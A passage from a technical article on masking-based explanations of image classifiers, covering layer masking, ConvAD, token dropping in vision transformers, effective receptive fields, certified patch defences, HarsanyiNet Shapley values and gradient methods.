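It also isn't obvious that a larger set is a better explanation. The October 2025 version argued that larger and more robust sets are likely to increase people's trust, but it included no user study. By the definition of a minimal set, a larger one means that more of the image had to be visible before the network reached the required confidence. There are two possible reasons for this, and the sizes are compatible with both. A fill colour may have been supplying evidence for the class, as in the photograph of the ibex, in which case ConvAD is right to require more real pixels.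 Or ConvAD's zeros may have damaged the network's ability to recognise what was visible, so that it needed extra pixels to compensate.

### How far the sets agree

Chanchal and colleagues measured the overlap between sets with the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no pixel in common. These are the averages over the six thresholds for ReX on ImageNet, where "layer masking" in the third row includes the ablated version:

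| Methods compared | ResNet-50 | RegNetY-12GF | EfficientNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant fills with each other | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| ConvAD with constant fills | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| ConvAD with layer masking | 0.24 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Layer masking with its ablated version | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.24 |

Differences in set size limit how high these scores can be. A set that covers 11 per cent of the image and lies entirely inside one that covers 24 per cent has a Dice score of only 0.63. Even so, the first row shows that changing the fill colour alone changes a large part of the set. With Grad-CAM, the sets from different fills agree better, scoring 0.72 to 0.82 on ImageNet, as expected if the fill affects only the extraction step.

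On ResNet-50, ConvAD's sets are more similar to those from constant fills than to those from layer masking. This fits the calculation above, in which ConvAD's mask disappears well before the end of the network. On RegNetY, ConvAD's sets are more similar to those from layer masking, so the explanation doesn't hold for all networks.

The last row is the most surprising because, if the ablated version differs only in using zeros at the edge, changing those edge values alters the result more than changing the fill colour does. ConvAD also leaves zeros at the edge.

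### How often a search finds a set

The paper's appendix adds a measure called discoverability, the share of the 150 images for which a method found a set whose confidence fell within a given range, such as 50 to 70 per cent of the original. Chanchal and colleagues want an explanation tool to find sets at every confidence level so that it can expose faults at each one.

A method with higher discoverability isn't always more accurate. Suppose a network recognises a bird only once the whole beak is visible, and its confidence then jumps from 5 to 95 per cent. An accurate method would find no sets in the middle confidence ranges and would score poorly. A set also counts as found if the network assigns its class because of the fill colour.

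On ResNet-50, ConvAD's discoverability was 1.96 times that of layer masking and 13.26 times that of the ablated version. On EfficientNet-V2, it was 1.15 times that of layer masking and 4.36 times that of the ablated version. On RegNetY, ConvAD scored 38 per cent higher than the ablated version, but layer masking was ahead of ConvAD by 3 per cent, a difference too small to mean much with 150 images per dataset.

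The large gap on ResNet-50 is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results, in which layer masking did much better than constant fills on a standard version of the same network. A difference in training could account for part of it, since layer masking loses its advantage on networks that have learned to handle grey areas. The set sizes also look odd. With Grad-CAM on PASCAL VOC, layer masking's average set on ResNet-50 covers 1.29 per cent of the image at every threshold from 0 to 0.7, although a stricter threshold should normally require more pixels. This suggests that the average was computed from very few images, or that the modified network's confidence hardly changes with the number of visible pixels. Either explanation would be consistent with the fault suggested by the reported mismatch on fully visible images, so ConvAD's lead over layer masking on ResNet-50 is weak evidence about the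 methods themselves.

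## Removing tokens from a transformer

A vision transformer cuts a 224 × 224 image into 196 patches, each 16 × 16 pixels, and converts each patch into a vector called a token. To hide a patch, a tester can delete its token before the first layer and run the network on the remaining tokens, a method called token dropping. The deleted patch needs no replacement values, and the mask stays the same at every layer, because of how transformers combine positions.

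### Attention as a weighted average

A linear layer turns the 768 numbers in a patch (16 × 16 pixels with three colour values each) into a token. The network then adds a position embedding, a learned vector for the patch's position in the grid. Most vision transformers also have a CLS token, which does not correspond to any patch and is usually used for the final classification. The tokens pass through a series of blocks, often 12. Each block has an attention layer, where tokens exchange information, and a small fully connected network that processes each token separately.

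An attention layer computes a score sᵢⱼ for every pair of tokens i and j. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is a weighted average of vectors vⱼ, one computed from each token:

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(sᵢₗ)

outputᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

The weights are positive and add up to 1. A residual connection then adds the output to token i's own vector.

### Dropping a token or blocking attention to it

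Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, leave every token in place and block attention to the hidden ones. In each attention layer, they set the hidden tokens' scores to a large negative number before the softmax, so that exp(sᵢⱼ) is in effect zero. If K is the set of kept tokens, the weights become

aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σ_{l in K} exp(sᵢₗ) for j in K, and 0 for every other j

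A network that contains only the tokens in K would compute the same softmax. The kept tokens enter the first block with the same vectors in both cases, so their attention outputs also match. The rest of the block processes each token separately, so the kept tokens enter the second block with matching vectors too, and so on up to the output. If the classifier averages the patch tokens instead of reading the CLS token, it must average only the kept ones.

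The argument holds only if every layer blocks the hidden tokens. Residual connections carry a hidden token's content forward, so any layer that didn't block it would pass that content to the kept tokens.

Dropping tokens takes less compute than blocking them. In *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026) estimate that 1,000 runs that each keep about a tenth of the tokens take as much compute as 93 full runs if the other tokens are dropped, and as much as 1,000 full runs if they are blocked.

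Other ways of hiding a token are not equivalent. Suppose an attention layer has three tokens, with exp(s) equal to 1, 2 and 5 and one-dimensional vectors v equal to 8, 8 and 2, and we want to hide the third token.

| Treatment of the third token | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 4.25 |
| Dropped, or blocked before the softmax | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 8 |
| Weight set to zero after the softmax | 0.125, 0.25, 0 | 3 |
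| Token's own vector set to zero | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 6 |

Both visible tokens have the value 8, so any average of them is 8. Only dropping or blocking gives that answer. A token of zeros still enters the average because, ignoring biases, its score is 0 and exp(0) is 1. *Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) tests rankings of important tokens by zeroing columns of the attention matrices and measuring how fast accuracy drops. Unless the tester rescales the remaining weights, part of such a drop comes from the missing weight rather than the missing content.

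Dividing by the sum over kept tokens resembles the scaling in partial convolution. That scaling made edge kernels worse because their positive and negative weights no longer cancelled. Attention weights are never negative, so the problem doesn't arise in the same form. But the rescaling can still be large, and in the example it multiplies the two visible tokens' weights by 2.7. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) warns that this rescaling makes the effect of blocking attention in a finished model hard to intuit.

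### A mask that never changes

A token present at the start is still present at the end, so the mask neither grows nor shrinks. If the hidden region consists of whole patches, there are no mixed units at the input. This is the submanifold rule from convolutional networks, which keeps a position exactly when it was kept before.

Chanchal and colleagues' threshold rule would not work for attention without changes. Every token takes input from all the others, so at τ = 0 a single visible patch would make every position count as visible after one layer. Chanchal and colleagues list extending Activation-Deactivation to transformers as future work.

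Token dropping also requires attention to be the only operation that mixes positions. Some transformers begin with convolutions or merge neighbouring tokens between stages. Those layers need a complete grid, and merging hidden tokens with visible ones creates mixed units again.

### Position and patch size

Balasubramanian and Feizi write that dropping tokens makes a transformer completely insensitive to the mask's fill colour and shape. They are right about colour, since there is no fill. But the remaining tokens keep their position embeddings, so the missing positions reveal the mask's shape. A transformer could in principle still recognise a sunglasses-shaped mask, at a resolution of 16 pixels. The broken-mask test could measure how much a given transformer uses this shape information.

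The same leak affects classifiers that generate their own mask. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) describes a network whose first stage processes the whole image and selects regions. The second stage classifies the image with attention to everything else blocked in each layer, so it can't use the hidden pixels directly. However, the choice of regions may carry information about those pixels.

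Patches also limit how precisely a tester can remove part of an image. Jain and colleagues drop a token if any part of its patch should be hidden. The edges of the central 112 × 112 square in the ResNet-50 example run through the middle of patches, so this rule removes 8 × 8 patches, or 128 × 128 pixels, which is 31 per cent more area than intended. Layer masking can follow the original outline at the input, although its mask becomes coarser with depth.

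### How the two kinds of network react

Jain and colleagues compared two pairs of similarly sized networks. The main pair was ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and the vision transformer ViT-S, with 22 million; the smaller pair was ResNet-18 and ViT-T. They trained all four on ImageNet with only random crops and horizontal flips as augmentation, so the training images contained no artificial grey areas or pasted rectangles.

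They then removed 16 × 16 patches from 10,000 validation images in three different orders, which were random, most salient first, and least salient first. They painted the patches black for the ResNets and dropped the corresponding tokens for the transformers. They measured saliency with maps from a ResNet-50 and used the same orders for both kinds of network.

With half the patches removed at random, ViT-S still spread its predictions almost evenly over the classes, while ResNet-50 often predicted "maze" or "crossword puzzle". ViT-S also kept its original predictions after losing large parts of the image, whereas ResNet-50's predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were removed first.

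When a prediction changed, Jain and colleagues measured how closely the new class was related to the old one in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. Once a quarter of the image was hidden, ResNet-50's new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph, while ViT-S tended to predict a related class, such as "sea slug" for one of the flatworm images.

Similar differences appeared with other convolutional networks, fill colours, patch sizes and superpixels. In a more practical test, Jain and colleagues removed people from 21,634 photographs in MS-COCO, a collection with several labelled objects per image, and checked which other objects the networks still identified. ViT-S's predictions for those objects changed less than ResNet-50's.

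The main comparison changes both the network and the removal method, so it can't show how much dropping tokens contributes. In a further experiment, Jain and colleagues painted patches black for ViT-S too. ViT-S still had much less missingness bias than ResNet-50, and dropping the tokens reduced the bias further, so much of the advantage comes from the transformer rather than token dropping. Balasubramanian and Feizi likewise found transformers more robust than ResNets, even when the ResNets used layer masking.

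One likely reason is that a transformer's first layer processes each patch separately. If a black square fills a whole patch, no patch contains both black and visible pixels, so the layer has no false edge to detect. A black superpixel covers only part of some patches, which creates false edges inside them.

### LIME with dropped tokens

LIME's rankings for ResNet-50 depended on the colour used to fill masked regions. Token dropping uses no fill colour, so it avoids this inconsistency, but that doesn't show that its rankings are right.

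A better test is to remove the highest-ranked patches and count how many predictions change. Jain and colleagues compared four rankings for each network: its own LIME ranking, one from the same architecture trained with a different random seed, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, all four changed predictions at about the same rate. On ViT-S, removing patches by its own ranking changed predictions fastest, followed by the ranking from the second ViT-S. The ResNet's ranking and the random one had little effect.

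The test can thus tell good rankings from bad ones on the transformer and even distinguish two copies of the same architecture. On each network, the researchers used the same removal method for the explanations and the test, which could favour the network's own ranking. But they also did this on ResNet-50, and its own ranking had no advantage there.

### Training with missing tokens

A transformer that has always received 196 patch tokens may work poorly when given only 60. Jain and colleagues retrained ViT-S with half its tokens dropped at random and found that its behaviour hardly changed, so they concluded that testers can use the original network. Covert and colleagues, by contrast, found that random masking during training was important for handling partial images.

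The studies used different measures, which may explain part of the disagreement. Jain and colleagues counted changes in the top class. Covert and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions for the full and the partial image, which also registers changes in confidence. If a network's confidence in "dog" falls from 99 to 60 per cent, the top class stays the same but the divergence rises. Covert and colleagues also used smaller datasets, including medical X-rays.

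For networks trained without masking, Covert and colleagues propose fine-tuning a copy of the network. The copy's ideal output for a partial image is the original network's average prediction over all images with the same visible patches. This defines "absent" exactly, but it differs from removing the patches. If a dog's snout is hidden and nearly all dogs have snouts, the copy's output will be much the same as if the snout were visible, as with generative inpainting. As with retraining, the explanation then describes the copy rather than the original network.

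### Removing tokens at a late block

Before the first block, a token contains only its own patch and position. Each attention layer then copies content between tokens, so deleting a token after one of these layers leaves copies of its patch's content in other tokens and may also delete content from other patches.

*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) gives evidence of such copying in a ViT-B/16. Hiding up to 70 per cent of the patches at the input, starting with those whose features scored highest, did not reduce accuracy. These patches were mostly background, yet their features correlated strongly with the CLS token. The paper suggests that information about the object had spread into them. A test at a late block could therefore attribute evidence from the object to the background.

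Khadka, Kacker and colleagues (2026), in *DD-CAM*, intervene at the last block. They look for a small set of patch tokens that preserves the prediction when all the others are set to zero. The search uses delta debugging, a method for finding the part of an input that makes a program fail:

1. Split the current set in two and try the network without each half.
2. If the prediction survives, discard that half and start again with the rest.
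3. If neither half can go, split the set into smaller parts and repeat.
4. Stop when removing any single token would change the prediction.

If only tokens 2 and 4 out of eight matter, the search discards 5 to 8 first, then 1, then 3.

DD-CAM always keeps the CLS token. By the last block of a 12-block transformer, this token has already attended to the patches in 11 blocks, so very few patch tokens, or perhaps none, may be enough to preserve the prediction. DD-CAM therefore finds which tokens the network still needs in the last block's attention, whereas a minimal sufficient pixel set contains the parts of the image that are enough on their own. Testing whether DD-CAM's tokens meet that standard would require keeping only their patches from the first block onwards.

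Zeroed tokens still receive attention, as the three-token example shows, so zeroing does not restrict the last attention layer to the selected patches, although Khadka and colleagues state that it does. If six selected patches and the CLS token each have exp(s) = 5 and 190 zeroed patches each have exp(s) = 1, the zeroed patches receive 84 per cent of the attention weight. Blocking attention to the zeroed patches would produce the restriction the paper describes.

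### Early and late removal compared

Wyatt and colleagues removed about 90 per cent of the patch tokens at four depths in eight pretrained transformers. They kept one to four square blocks of neighbouring patches, drew 1,000 such selections per image, and used them all at every depth. The table gives the percentage of predictions by four of the models on ImageNet that stayed the same.

| Model | Before the first block | After 3 blocks | After 6 blocks | After 9 blocks |
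|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 B/16 | 48.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 58.1 |
| DeiT B/16 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 50.4 | 68.9 |
| EVA-02 B/14 | 17.0 | 28.8 | 43.2 | 62.8 |
| SigLIP 2 B/16 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 8.7 | 38.8 |

All eight models kept more of their predictions when patches were removed at the latest depth tested than when they were removed before the first block. The latest depth was after nine blocks in seven of the models and after 18 in the larger DINOv3 L/16. EVA-02 kept nearly four times as many predictions with the later removal, although the same patches remained in both cases. By then, the removed patches had probably passed on useful information, but there were also fewer blocks left for their absence to disrupt.

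The depth often affects the ranking of patches less than it affects their measured importance. Wyatt and colleagues ranked patches by how much keeping each one raised the network's confidence and compared the rankings across depths. The average rank correlation was between 0.75 and 0.91 for seven models, but only 0.28 for SigLIP 2.

Unlike the other models, SigLIP 2 has no CLS token or other extra tokens. Transformers tend to gather information about the whole image in a few tokens with unusually large values, called sinks. In most models the sinks include the extra tokens, which the test always keeps. In SigLIP 2 they form on background patches from about the sixth block. When Wyatt and colleagues protected the five patch tokens with the largest values after six blocks, the share of unchanged predictions rose from 8.7 to 36.6 per cent. Protecting five random tokens raised it only to 11.7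 per cent. A patch of empty background can therefore look essential when tokens are removed late in the network, because its token stores a summary of the image.

Protecting tokens barely helps SigLIP 2 before the first block, where no token yet holds such a summary. Dropping 90 per cent of the tokens there left only 1 per cent of its predictions unchanged, compared with 17 to 56 per cent for the other seven models with the same selections. Lost content alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. SigLIP 2 seems to have a missingness bias that token dropping doesn't avoid, unlike the small classifiers that Jain and colleagues tested in 2022.

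## What a propagated mask proves about influence

If the tester clears the hidden pixels first, the output of layer masking or ConvAD cannot depend on them. This guarantee applies only to the modified run and does not show whether the original network used the region when it classified the whole photograph. The tester can partly determine this from the mask, because two of the update rules support exact statements about the original network's units.

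### Two guarantees

Under the strict rule, a layer keeps a unit only if every input in the unit's window was kept. The same is true of those inputs, layer by layer, down to the image. Every pixel in a kept unit's receptive field is therefore visible, so changing the hidden region cannot change the unit's value.

At τ = 0, a layer drops a unit only if all of its inputs were dropped. The receptive field of a dropped unit therefore lies entirely inside the hidden region, so the unit's value doesn't depend on the visible part of the image. This is the same theorem with hidden and visible exchanged. Both versions hold with padding, because the padded zeros are the same for every image.

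Both guarantees can rule out influence, but neither can establish it, because a connected pixel may still have no effect.

Intermediate thresholds provide neither guarantee, even in a single layer. With a majority rule and the kernel 1 1 1, a unit whose window has the mask 110 stays active even though its value includes a hidden input. A unit whose window has the mask 100 switches off even though its value includes a visible input.

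Residual additions need a rule that matches the one for convolutions. The guarantee for kept units requires keeping a sum only if both branches are kept, while the guarantee for deactivated units requires keeping it if either branch is kept. Balasubramanian and Feizi use τ = 0 for convolutions and the "both" rule for additions, a combination that preserves neither guarantee.

In the earlier example of a hidden central square in ResNet-50, layer masking deactivates 16 of the 49 final units and keeps the other 33. But visible pixels reach all 16 deactivated units and hidden pixels reach all 33 kept units, so the final mask proves nothing about any of them. ConvAD at τ = 0 still guarantees that no visible pixel reaches a deactivated unit, provided its mask follows the branch with the convolutions. In this example, however, no deactivated units remain by the end.

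### Receptive fields larger than the image

The strict rule gives the guarantee a tester usually wants, but in a modern network it rarely leaves any units that the guarantee applies to. ResNet-50 has a 483-pixel receptive field, so hiding any single pixel drops all 49 final units. PyTorch's version has a slightly narrower field, and the only exceptions there are pixels in the last ten rows or columns.

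A global operation, such as the averaging in a squeeze-and-excitation block, has the same effect at once. After the first such block, one hidden pixel makes the strict rule drop every unit, and with τ = 0, one visible pixel keeps every unit. An attention layer likewise connects all the tokens it receives.

These connections may be very weak. In a layer of 56 × 56 units, changing one unit's value by 1 changes the channel's average by 1/3136, or about 0.0003. The strict rule treats this connection the same as one that determines the whole output.

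### The effective receptive field

Luo and colleagues define a unit's effective receptive field as the pixels that have a non-negligible effect on that unit, and they measure the effect by the gradient. Their argument that the field is bell-shaped is easiest to follow as a random walk.

A route from a unit down to the image takes one step per layer. With a kernel of width 3, each step goes one position left, straight down or one position right. If all weights are equal, the gradient at a pixel is proportional to the number of routes that end there. Counting routes is thus the same as asking where a walker ends up after n random steps. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps approximately follows a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution. For a kernel of width k, its standard deviation is

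σ = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 50 layers of width 3, σ is about 5.8 pixels, while the receptive field is 101 pixels wide. Along one dimension, about 95 per cent of the routes end within the central 23 pixels. In two dimensions, about 91 per cent end within the central 23-by-23 square, which covers about 5 per cent of the field's area. *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training* (2022) describes the same process in the other direction, with each pixel diffusing a little further at every layer.

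The proof requires positive weights that are the same in every layer. Luo and colleagues extend it to random weights by applying the argument to the variance of the gradient, since variances are never negative. For ReLUs, they must also assume that whether a unit is active is independent of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so the shape in a trained network has to be measured. In one of their networks, which labels street scenes, the full field was 505 pixels wide, and the effective field grew from about 100 pixels in diameter before training to about 150 afterwards.

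In *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2021) measured the effective receptive fields of PyTorch's pretrained ResNets. They took the central unit of the final 7 × 7 grid, computed its gradient with respect to every pixel, discarded negative values and averaged the rest over a set of bird photographs. They then fitted a bell curve to the averages in each direction.

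| Network | Width of full receptive field | Fitted σ, horizontal and vertical |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 899 | 96.1, 97.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 427 | 64.8, 62.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 971 | 60.1, 60.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 1451 | 60.6, 58.7 |

From ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, the full receptive field more than triples in width, but the effective receptive field does not grow. This contradicts the square-root growth that Luo and colleagues derived. Residual connections are a likely reason. They let a signal skip most layers, so a deep ResNet may behave like a collection of shallower networks.

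The bell curve also leaves out fine detail. Kim and colleagues found a checkerboard pattern in which neighbouring pixels differ markedly in their effect, so hiding one pixel can matter much more than hiding the one next to it. The pattern arises when a kernel of odd width moves two positions at a time, because some inputs then fall into more windows than others.

Large kernels spread influence more widely. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) measured the smallest central area that contains half of the pixels' total contribution, using images enlarged to 1024 × 1024 pixels. This area was 3.2 per cent of the image for ResNet-101 and 3.9 per cent for ResNet-152. For RepLKNet-31, which has kernels up to 31 positions wide, it was 43.2 per cent, close to the 50 per cent that an even spread would give.

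The fields of more recent networks vary in shape as well as width. Wang and Xi (2025) show in *UniConvNet* that the fields of two large-kernel networks, SLaK-T and UniRepLKNet-T, no longer have the bell shape. Their network combines kernels 7, 9 and 11 positions wide to get a wide field that still falls off smoothly from the centre. This comparison relies on pictures of the fields.

The effective field also depends on what a network has learned. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), the measured field grew from layer to layer in trained vision transformers but barely grew in untrained ones. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) includes a non-vision model that predicts a curve from scattered points and could in principle use points at any distance. When the model was trained on periodic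 curves, 44 per cent of its sensitivity lay close to the point it was predicting, compared with 96 per cent when it was trained on curves with only short-range structure. A mask update rule that ignores the weights would treat the two trained models identically.

### Why equal counting misjudges influence

The threshold rule gives every position in a window the same weight, which can be far from that position's share of the routes. For example, with three stacked 3 × 3 convolutions, the top unit has a 7 × 7 receptive field and 729 routes.

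| Hidden pixels | Share of pixels hidden | Share of routes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Central 3 × 3 block | 18% | 50% |
| Outermost ring | 49% | 14% |

Hiding the ring removes more than twice as many pixels but less than a third as many routes. None of the main rules distinguishes the two cases. The strict rule drops the top unit in both. The unit stays active in both at τ = 0, and at τ = 0.5 when every layer applies the threshold in turn. The route counts are a better approximation but still inexact, because real kernels have unequal weights of both signs.

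However, an effective receptive field cannot replace the strict test as a proof. It averages gradients over many images, so a pixel with a small average effect may still matter a lot in one image or after a large change to its value.

Attacks on classifiers show how large the gap can be. In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) pasted adversarial patches, with pixels chosen to cause an error, onto 5,000 ImageNet photographs. Each patch covered 3 per cent of the image, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.9 per cent of the photographs.

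Xiang and colleagues also classified each position of the final grid separately. The patch raised the share of wrong local predictions from 59.9 to 84.4 per cent, a much smaller change than in the overall prediction, which almost always failed. They explain that the patch produces extremely large values at some positions, and these dominate the average. Even if the effective field limits how many units a patch changes substantially, those units can still change the output greatly.

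### Networks with small receptive fields

The strict test becomes useful again when receptive fields are small. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNet, a variant of ResNet-50 that classifies an image from small local features without using their arrangement. With features of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among BagNet's top five predictions for 87.6 per cent of ImageNet images. With 17 × 17 pixels, it matched AlexNet, a 2012 network.

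In such a network, a hidden or altered patch can reach only a limited number of final units. Let the patch be p pixels wide, the receptive fields r pixels wide, and neighbouring fields s pixels apart. A field overlaps the patch only if its left edge starts at one of p + r − 1 consecutive positions. Because the left edges are s pixels apart, at most

⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉

of them fall in that range along each dimension, where the brackets mean rounding up. The following table applies this to a 32 × 32 patch, which covers 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image. The first two rows assume fields 8 pixels apart and no padding.

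| Receptive field | Final grid | Units the patch can reach | Share of grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 pixels | 26 × 26 | 6 × 6 = 36 | 5% |
| 33 pixels | 24 × 24 | 8 × 8 = 64 | 11% |
| 483 pixels (ResNet-50) | 7 × 7 | all 49 | 100% |

With 17-pixel receptive fields, the strict rule keeps at least 640 of the 676 units, and the patch provably affects none of the kept units.

Turning this into a guarantee about the class also requires a limit on how much each unit can contribute. Suppose every unit gives each class a score between 0 and 1, and the network averages the scores over all 676 units. Changing 36 units can lower the leading class's average by at most 36/676, or about 0.053, and raise another class's average by at most the same amount. If the leading class is ahead by more than 0.107, no content in the patch can change the prediction.

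An ordinary network doesn't limit its local scores in this way, so one corrupted unit could outweigh all the others. PatchGuard addresses this with robust masking, which finds groups of units with abnormally large evidence for a class and removes them before adding up the rest. For some images, Xiang and colleagues can prove that the prediction stays correct whatever the patch contains and wherever it is placed.

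These theorems apply only to networks that cannot combine distant parts of the image before the final average. That is a serious restriction for many classifiers, and the low accuracy of the version with 17-pixel features reflects it.

### HarsanyiNet

*HarsanyiNet* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) builds the strict rule into the network itself to compute Shapley values. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a reward among cooperating players. In a network, an input's Shapley value is the change in output when that input becomes visible, averaged over all the orders in which the inputs could appear. Computing it directly for n inputs requires the output for all 2ⁿ masks.

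Shapley values are easier to compute if the output can be split into interactions. The Harsanyi interaction of a set of inputs is the part of the output that appears only when the whole set is present. For example, an eye, a nose and a mouth together might add something to a face score beyond what any smaller group of them adds. Each interaction is divided equally among its inputs, and an input's Shapley value is the sum of its shares. The interactions aren't visible in an ordinary network, so finding them all takes as much computation as calculating the Shapley values directly.

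In HarsanyiNet, each unit represents one interaction. The network computes a unit's value as follows:

1. Take a weighted sum of the unit's inputs, which are units that training selected from earlier layers.
2. Set the result to zero if any of those inputs is zero.
3. Apply a ReLU.

Because of the second step, hiding any part of a unit's receptive field sets the unit to zero. If its whole receptive field is visible, it has the same value as in the complete image. The output is a weighted sum of the units in all layers, so the Shapley value of input i is

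φ(i) = Σ wᵤzᵤ / |Rᵤ|, summed over the units u whose receptive field Rᵤ contains i

where zᵤ is the unit's value, wᵤ is its weight in the output, and |Rᵤ| is the number of inputs in its receptive field. Here is a network with three inputs and three units:

| Receptive field | Contribution wz | Share of a | Share of b | Share of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 2 | – | 2 | – |
| a, b | 4 | 2 | 2 | – |
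| a, b, c | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The Shapley values are 3, 5 and 1, which add up to the output of 9. The same pass gives the output under every mask. Hiding c removes only the last unit and leaves an output of 6, while hiding a removes the last two units and leaves an output of 2.

In an ordinary ResNet, the strict rule leaves no units near the output. HarsanyiNet avoids this because its units can have small receptive fields and its early layers feed the output directly.

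Chen and colleagues checked the values on CIFAR-10 by choosing 12 input positions per image and computing their Shapley values from the definition, which takes 4,096 masks. The error was about 0.00000007, which is rounding error. Methods that estimate Shapley values by sampling masks needed thousands of runs to become reasonably accurate.

The method's main drawback is that it needs a purpose-built network, so it cannot explain an existing classifier. HarsanyiNet reached 89.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, well below the best ordinary classifiers. Shallow ShapNet, an earlier design that also gives exact values, reached only 20.5 per cent because its units could combine only a few inputs.

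In the image version, the Shapley values refer to positions in a grid of features rather than to pixels. An ordinary convolution, a pooling layer and a ReLU first turn the image into this grid. Hiding a position means setting all its features to zero, which is also what the ReLU outputs when none of those features are detected there. The Shapley values are exact for this definition of absence, but absence could be defined differently.

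### Intervals of possible values

A mask records only whether a unit could depend on the hidden region. One can instead record the range of values the unit could take, given everything the region might contain. Each visible pixel has a single value, and each hidden pixel has an interval, such as 0 to 1. Each layer then computes the lowest and highest outputs that its input intervals allow. A weighted sum is lowest when inputs with positive weights are at the low end of their intervals and inputs with negative weights are at the high end.

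Consider a two-layer network in which a is visible and equal to 2, and b is hidden and lies between 0 and 1. The first layer has two units:

- h₁ = max(0, a − b) lies between 1 and 2.
- h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1) also lies between 1 and 2.

If the output is h₁ + h₂, the intervals give a range from 2 to 4. Suppose this is the score of the predicted class and the only other class has a fixed score of 1.5. The prediction then cannot change, whatever b is. This result covers every possible fill, unlike a test with a fill colour.

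The range is valid, but it can be much too wide. Here h₁ is 2 − b and h₂ is 1 + b, so their sum is always 3 and b has no influence on it. The calculated range is wider because the calculation treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. With a rival score of 2.5, it would fail to prove that the prediction is safe, although it is. For the output h₁ − h₂, the same intervals give −1 to 1, which is exact. In deep networks, excess width can build up from layer to layer.

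Intervals can also prove more than the strict mask does. In the earlier example f(a, b) = max(0, a − b), suppose a is −1 and b lies between 0 and 5. Then a − b lies between −6 and −1, so the ReLU always outputs 0. The strict rule would drop this unit because b is hidden, but the interval proves that b doesn't affect the unit's output.

According to Xiang and colleagues, the first certified defence against adversarial patches used this technique, known as interval bound propagation. They say the defence had limited accuracy on clean images and could certify only a limited share of images.

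The same bounds can certify an explanation. A set of pixels is provably sufficient if the predicted class keeps the highest score whatever values the other pixels take. This condition is much stronger than the one Chanchal and colleagues use in their search for minimal sufficient pixel sets, which requires the prediction to hold for only one way of hiding the other pixels.

One can find a provably sufficient set by starting with every pixel fixed and trying to free one at a time, letting it take any value. If the bounds still prove the class, the pixel stays free, and otherwise it returns to its original value. Suppose the predicted class leads by 3a + b − c, where the pixels a, b and c lie between 0 and 1 and have actual values of 1, 1 and 0. The lead is 4. Freeing c lowers the guaranteed lead to 3, and freeing b as well lowers it to 2. Freeing a too would lower it to −1, so a has to stay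 fixed, and a alone is provably sufficient.

With looser bounds, the search keeps more pixels than necessary. But even perfect bounds would not produce small sufficient sets for an ordinary ResNet-50. Xiang and colleagues caused misclassification in nearly all the photographs they attacked by changing a patch covering 3 per cent of the image. If a photograph was classified correctly before such an attack succeeded, the other 97 per cent of its pixels cannot be proved sufficient for that class.

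## Comparison with gradients and class activation maps

Each masking test covers one region and needs a new run of the network. Gradients score every pixel at once without a mask or fill value, but they measure the effect of changing a pixel very slightly rather than removing it. Class activation maps, of which Grad-CAM is the best known, combine gradients with the activations of a late layer. Several researchers have tested such methods on networks where part of the image provably cannot affect the output, so any score given to that part is an error.

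### The input gradient

The gradient score of a pixel p for class c is usually

S(p) = Σ |∂f_c/∂x[p, k]|, summed over the colour channels k

where f_c is the score for the class before the softmax. One backward pass computes all the derivatives. It starts at the class score and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the image. For a 224 × 224 colour photograph, this gives 150,528 derivatives.

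The gradient can be zero for a pixel that matters because of saturation, described earlier. For example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0.

A nonzero gradient proves that a pixel influences the score, because it means that some small change to the pixel alters the score. A pixel with no connection to the output has a gradient of exactly zero, because the chain rule makes the derivative a sum over all routes from the pixel to the output. Each route contributes the product of the weights and slopes along it. The strict mask update rule keeps a unit only if no hidden pixel connects to it. It can therefore prove that a region has no influence on the score, and an exact gradient cannot contradict that proof.

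### Integrated gradients

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) deals with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight path from a baseline image x′, such as a black one, to the actual image x. The score of input i is

IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

If the baseline in the example is 0, the slope along the path from 0 to 2 is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the same as the change that removal produces.

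Integrated gradients add up to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the network's outputs for the image x and the baseline x′. This property is called completeness. If the image and the baseline differ in only one input and their outputs differ, that input therefore gets a nonzero score.

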